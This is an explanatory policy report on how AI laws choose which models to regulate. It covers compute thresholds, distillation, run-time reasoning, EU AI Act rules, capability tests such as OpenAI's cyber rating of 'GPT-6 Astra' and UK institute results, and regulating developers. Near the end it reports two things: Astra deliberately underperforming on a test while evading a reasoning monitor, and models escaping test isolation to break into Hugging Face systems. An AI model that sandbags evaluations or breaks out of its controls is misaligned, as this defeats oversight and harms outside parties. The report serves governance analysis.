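In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The student can learn much of what the parent can do, with far less compute than the parent's training took. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent toward the student's total.

Suppose a parent model with 400 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. It then generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a student model, using about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^23 in total. Training the student takes another 5 × 10^24 operations, bringing the student's total to 5.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the parent's training counted, the total would be 5.6 × 10^25.

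Excluding the parent model's training compute from a distilled model's total is generous to providers, but including it would cause a worse problem. Any small model distilled from a very large one would exceed the threshold, even if it ran on a phone and could only summarise emails. A company that distilled a competitor's model also might not know how much compute the competitor had used.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This would have excluded the email summariser and included expensive copies of the most powerful models, but the developer would still have had to know whether the original model was a frontier model.

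Distillation is one of several ways to get more capability from less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four others: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving a model more compute when it answers questions.

### Reasoning at run time

Reasoning models spend extra compute on each question, for instance by working through many steps or trying several solutions before they answer. *Beyond Training* points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one count only the compute used in training, not at run time.

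*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more compute at run time could make thresholds based on training compute ineffective. A model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute at run time. It would still be well below every threshold for the most powerful models, even though a model trained with 10^27 operations is above all of them.

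Those numbers are illustrative. Cost also limits how widely people could use such a model. If an ordinary answer cost one cent, an answer that used 10,000 times as much compute would cost $100. Few people would pay that for help with an email, but it would not deter a criminal looking for a way into a bank's network. The objection is therefore strongest for rare and dangerous uses, which are much of the reason for regulating these models.

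Researchers have proposed two repairs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models that have had further training to make good use of run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would combine both kinds of compute in a single score, a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)

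If the weights *a* and *b* were equal, a tenfold increase in run-time compute would raise the score by the same amount as a tenfold increase in training compute.

The score is closer to what makes a model powerful, but it gives up an important advantage of a compute threshold, because the provider would not know the score before release. Customers can often choose how long a model reasons and may run it on their own machines, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. The lower threshold avoids this because it depends on how the provider trained the model, but lawyers would have to argue about which training methods count.

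### Efficient new models and outdated large ones

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek reported that V3, trained with about one eleventh of the compute, beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek used. Because the EU bases its presumption of systemic risk on training compute, the presumption covers Llama but not V3.

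One response is to measure "effective compute", which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a way to account for better algorithms. If a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, each operation counts double. DeepSeek-V3's effective compute, measured by the standards of Llama's training, would then be at least 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But this requires first measuring the improvement by comparing what the models can do, and Erben and colleagues warn that the necessary experiments are prohibitively expensive.

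They also find that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, because developers now get more of their gains from synthetic data, reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time. They defend the threshold on the grounds that it doesn't need to be perfect, since the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* similarly recommends using compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

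This defence works better for models above the threshold than for those below it. Providers of models above the threshold want to avoid the duties, so they have a strong reason to point out a mistaken classification. But the Commission has to spot unusually capable models below the threshold itself, because their providers have no reason to volunteer that information.

The number of models above the threshold is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how many publicly available models were above it in April 2025 and forecasts the number for the end of 2028.

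| Training compute | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecasts extrapolate from past trends, and they may be too high if developers move more of their compute from training to run time. Even so, the Commission would struggle to examine this many models closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At the median forecast, each staff member would have four to five models to cover.

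### How a provider can contest the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pretraining starts, which means a provider may have to give notice before the model exists.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out how to rebut the presumption. With its notification, the provider can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines add several conditions:

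- The provider has to produce the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results.
- The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
- The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.
- Safety measures are not a reason to exempt a model, because they reduce its risks without removing the need to manage them.

The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end at that point, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

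A European company that trained a model in late 2026 with the same compute and abilities as Llama 3.1 405B would have a good argument that it was not among "the most advanced models". The Commission does not read that phrase as a fixed level of ability, and the best models have improved greatly since 2024. Using almost four times the threshold compute would count against the company, but the legal definition concerns capability, so reliable test results should matter more. If the company notified the Commission before training, it would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities.

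The Commission can also classify a model that is below the threshold. It considers criteria such as the number of users, how well the model scales and which tools it can use. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

No rebuttal or designation of this kind appears to be public. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. Without such a list, outsiders cannot tell which providers accept that their models are covered.

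### Whether to raise the number

The European Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. It can also add other benchmarks and indicators, which might allow it to take run-time compute into account. In an earlier set of answers, the Commission said an update would aim to keep singling out the most advanced models.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

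In April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that month, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens more models would probably cross it within months. The amended Act of July 2026 kept it at 10^25. The scientific panel that the Commission appointed in June could advise on the threshold, but its initial work concerns specific risks and evaluations, not the threshold, according to the European Commission's announcement *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

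Erben and colleagues recommended raising the compute threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledged that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with older models are reasons to raise it.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have had a major drawback. Within months of the recommendation, GPT-5 would have fallen below the new threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the Commission would have had to designate it separately. The change also would not have kept the number of models small for long. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26, at least four times as many as Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine.

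They also considered a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, which would include GPT-5 and exclude Llama 3.1 405B. If a competitor then trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and GPT-5 would no longer be covered, even though it had not changed. A moving threshold fits the Act's focus on the most advanced models, but providers could no longer tell whether their own models were covered without knowing how much compute their competitors had used, which many keep secret.

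## Capability thresholds as an alternative

Compute matters to regulators mainly because it helps predict what a model can do. A capability threshold is based on the ability itself, which is more closely tied to harm. For example, a law could cover a model once tests show that it can break into a well-defended computer network. A model that gained this ability with little training compute, through distillation or extra reasoning at run time, is as dangerous as one that needed a huge training run, and a capability threshold would cover both.

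Such a test can also reveal abilities that the provider never intended. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, thinks skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A rule based on intended purpose can miss a model that its provider built for programming but that is also good at hacking.

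The difficulty is that somebody has to design the test, run it and decide what counts as passing.

### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The EU already has a capability test for systemic risk, since its compute threshold only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64), as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines those capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models and sets no score. The definition could be read to cover only the one or two leading models or every model close to them, and nobody has said how close. As with a moving compute threshold, a model can also leave the category because its competitors improve. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra's release could take Sol out of the category without making Sol's abilities any safer.

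Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but does not name any. The Act's preamble adds that they should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk (European Commission, *Recital 111*). On a literal reading of Article 52 (reproduced by the European Commission), a provider must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below the compute threshold. This duty is weakened because the Act sets no benchmark score, so a provider can easily say that it did not know its model qualified.

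The Commission can still designate such a model itself, using the criteria on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page. The first criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute, cost, time or energy used in training. These mostly describe how the provider built the model. Later criteria cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model.

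The provider of a popular but mediocre model could object that popularity is not a capability. The Commission could answer that the Act also lets it designate a model for its impact. Since the annex doesn't weight the criteria, either side could find support in it.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A model trained solely on DNA sequences might help someone design a virus, and the annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input. But if the model can do nothing else, its provider has a strong argument that the chapter does not apply.

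### How OpenAI rated Astra

Companies' own safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities in more detail. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself, with thresholds called High and Critical.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws at every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". A hardened target is one whose owner has deliberately made it difficult to attack.

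OpenAI restricted its use of Astra before it was sure that the model met the Critical threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of it as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

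OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of them from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

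OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside company, had less success using Astra against the best-protected systems. On Irregular's main test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate on the hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

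A company that preferred a High rating could have made a reasonable case from that last finding, and could also have questioned whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. OpenAI chose the stricter rating. The attack on the official browser is good evidence for that rating, because the browser is a real product and its protections were switched on.

The rating allowed OpenAI to release the model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, trained it to refuse more requests for help with attacks, and limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. An internal advisory group then recommended release, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were enough. The leadership's decision mattered more than the rating, and the framework's definition of Critical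 gives no guidance on how to make it.

### The British test

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In earlier tests the institute had planted a weak point for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

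The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. In particular, they showed that the models could carry out a new attack from start to finish on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Several conditions of the test leave room for argument about that conclusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them:

- The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it.
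- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords.
- The models' cybersecurity safeguards were off.

The setup error is the most awkward for the rating, because a sceptic can say that a model that starts with a foothold inside the network did not attack "end-to-end". The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version. People can also disagree about whether a network without defenders is "hardened", because a company's security team is part of what makes its network hard to attack.

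Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, since the threshold concerns what the model can do and someone who stole it could remove them. But the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a longer or better-equipped attempt might achieve more. A pass is therefore much more informative than a failure. Together with OpenAI's own tests, the 23 successful attempts make the rating hard to dispute, even if each test is incomplete on its own.

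### When does a model have an ability?

A law with a capability threshold would have to specify how often a model must succeed. In April 2026, according to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier network test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That rate should probably count, because a criminal who can try ten times needs only one success. A provider could answer that a model that fails seven times in ten cannot do the task reliably.

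Test results also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. In its own expert-led tests, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. A provider that tested the same model with one agent for an hour might honestly report that it was harmless.

The scoring method can decide whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, with 80% as the level of concern. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions because of its safety training. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The higher score is safer for a regulator to use because someone may find a way around the refusals, but it gives the model credit for questions it might have got wrong.

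The level of concern is often a judgement too. OpenAI set it for three new biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and conceded that this was difficult.

Tests also become outdated quickly. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last, but models solved it the first time it was used. OpenAI has retired two older cybersecurity tests because its models had become too good at them. A statute that named its tests would soon cover almost every new model. Letting an agency choose the tests would avoid this problem, but developers would have less notice of what the law required.

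More troublingly, a model may underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning detected less than 11% of the deliberate errors, though the same monitor had detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming.

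The experiment shows how a dishonest provider could pass a test. A 16-point drop on the laboratory questions would have taken Astra's adjusted score from 90% to 74%, below the level of concern. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it hides abilities without being told to.

Companies that grade their own models have a reason to test them leniently. OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6.2 Astra is evidence that they don't always do so, because it slowed the company down and restricted its product. But a Critical rating also advertises a powerful model, and we can infer little from one strict decision about what a company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it. Outside testers help only if they have enough time. The institute tested Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on the 17th.

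### One score for everything

A legislature could rely on a combined index instead of single tests. Epoch AI publishes one, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *s* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one whose capability is two points higher should score 88%. The index therefore allows comparison of models tested on different benchmarks, and a benchmark that has become too easy matters less because harder ones can still separate the models. The European Commission could adopt such an index by delegated act.

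An index averages different abilities. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. A single score would not show those differences, and a model that was excellent at biology but ordinary at everything else could stay below the threshold. Scores also change when the index's publisher adds tests, so a model could cross a legal threshold because of a recalculation. An index would work better for deciding which models need closer testing than for deciding which are dangerous.

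### Regulating the developer

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law cover large developers as companies instead of classifying their models. It could, for instance, cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. The duties would apply to how the company works, including its security and its unreleased models.

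An incident at OpenAI in 2026 supports this. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told them to attack it. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered the incident, and one that applied only after test results were available would have come too late, because the harm happened during testing.

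The main objection to regulating developers by size is that size doesn't reliably indicate danger. A small company can distil a powerful model or modify an open one, and a developer can divide its spending among affiliates and partners. A rule for large developers would also cover their harmless projects, unless its duties depended on the risk of each project. OpenAI's paper recommends that governments require "frontier model developers" to secure their systems, but somebody still has to define "frontier". California's law does so with two triggers, compute and revenue.

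American legislators have also tried to regulate risk directly. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the version agreed with the governor dropped this ban. The ban would have covered critical harm from any cause, including causes that no test anticipated, but a developer could not have known in advance what a court would find unreasonable.

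A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would use compute to determine which developers must take part in a Department of Energy programme, which would test their models for dangers such as loss of control. Companies would no longer grade their own models, and the government could delay a release. The department would need experts and tests as good as the developers' own, and the short life of Zero Energy suggests that it would have to keep building new tests.

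### The four triggers compared

| | Use | Compute | Capability | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the answer known? | Before sale for intended purpose; after use for influence | Usually before training | After testing, and it can change with better tools | Usually once a year |
| Who decides first? | The provider or the employer | The provider | The provider, sometimes with outside testers | The company, from its accounts |
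| What does measuring cost? | Little for purpose, more for influence | Little | A great deal | Little |
| How can a company avoid it? | Reword the documents or add a reviewer | Distil a model or use more compute at run time | Test gently or hide abilities | Stay small or divide the spending |
| Which harms does it miss? | Those from unlisted uses | Those from efficient or small models | Those nobody tests for | Those from small companies |

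Capability identifies dangerous general models better than the other three criteria, but it is known latest and with the least certainty. It therefore works best after a first filter such as compute, as in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, though nobody then examines the models that the filter excludes.

None of the other three triggers covers a small model that screens job applicants. The hiring tool that scores 400 people can be far below every compute threshold. It would not meet a threshold for dangerous capabilities because it can only score applications, and a vendor with sales of €4 million is not a large developer. If OpenAI sold the same tool, a rule for large developers would cover the company, but duties aimed at cyberattacks and biological weapons would not require anyone to check whether the tool unfairly rejects women.
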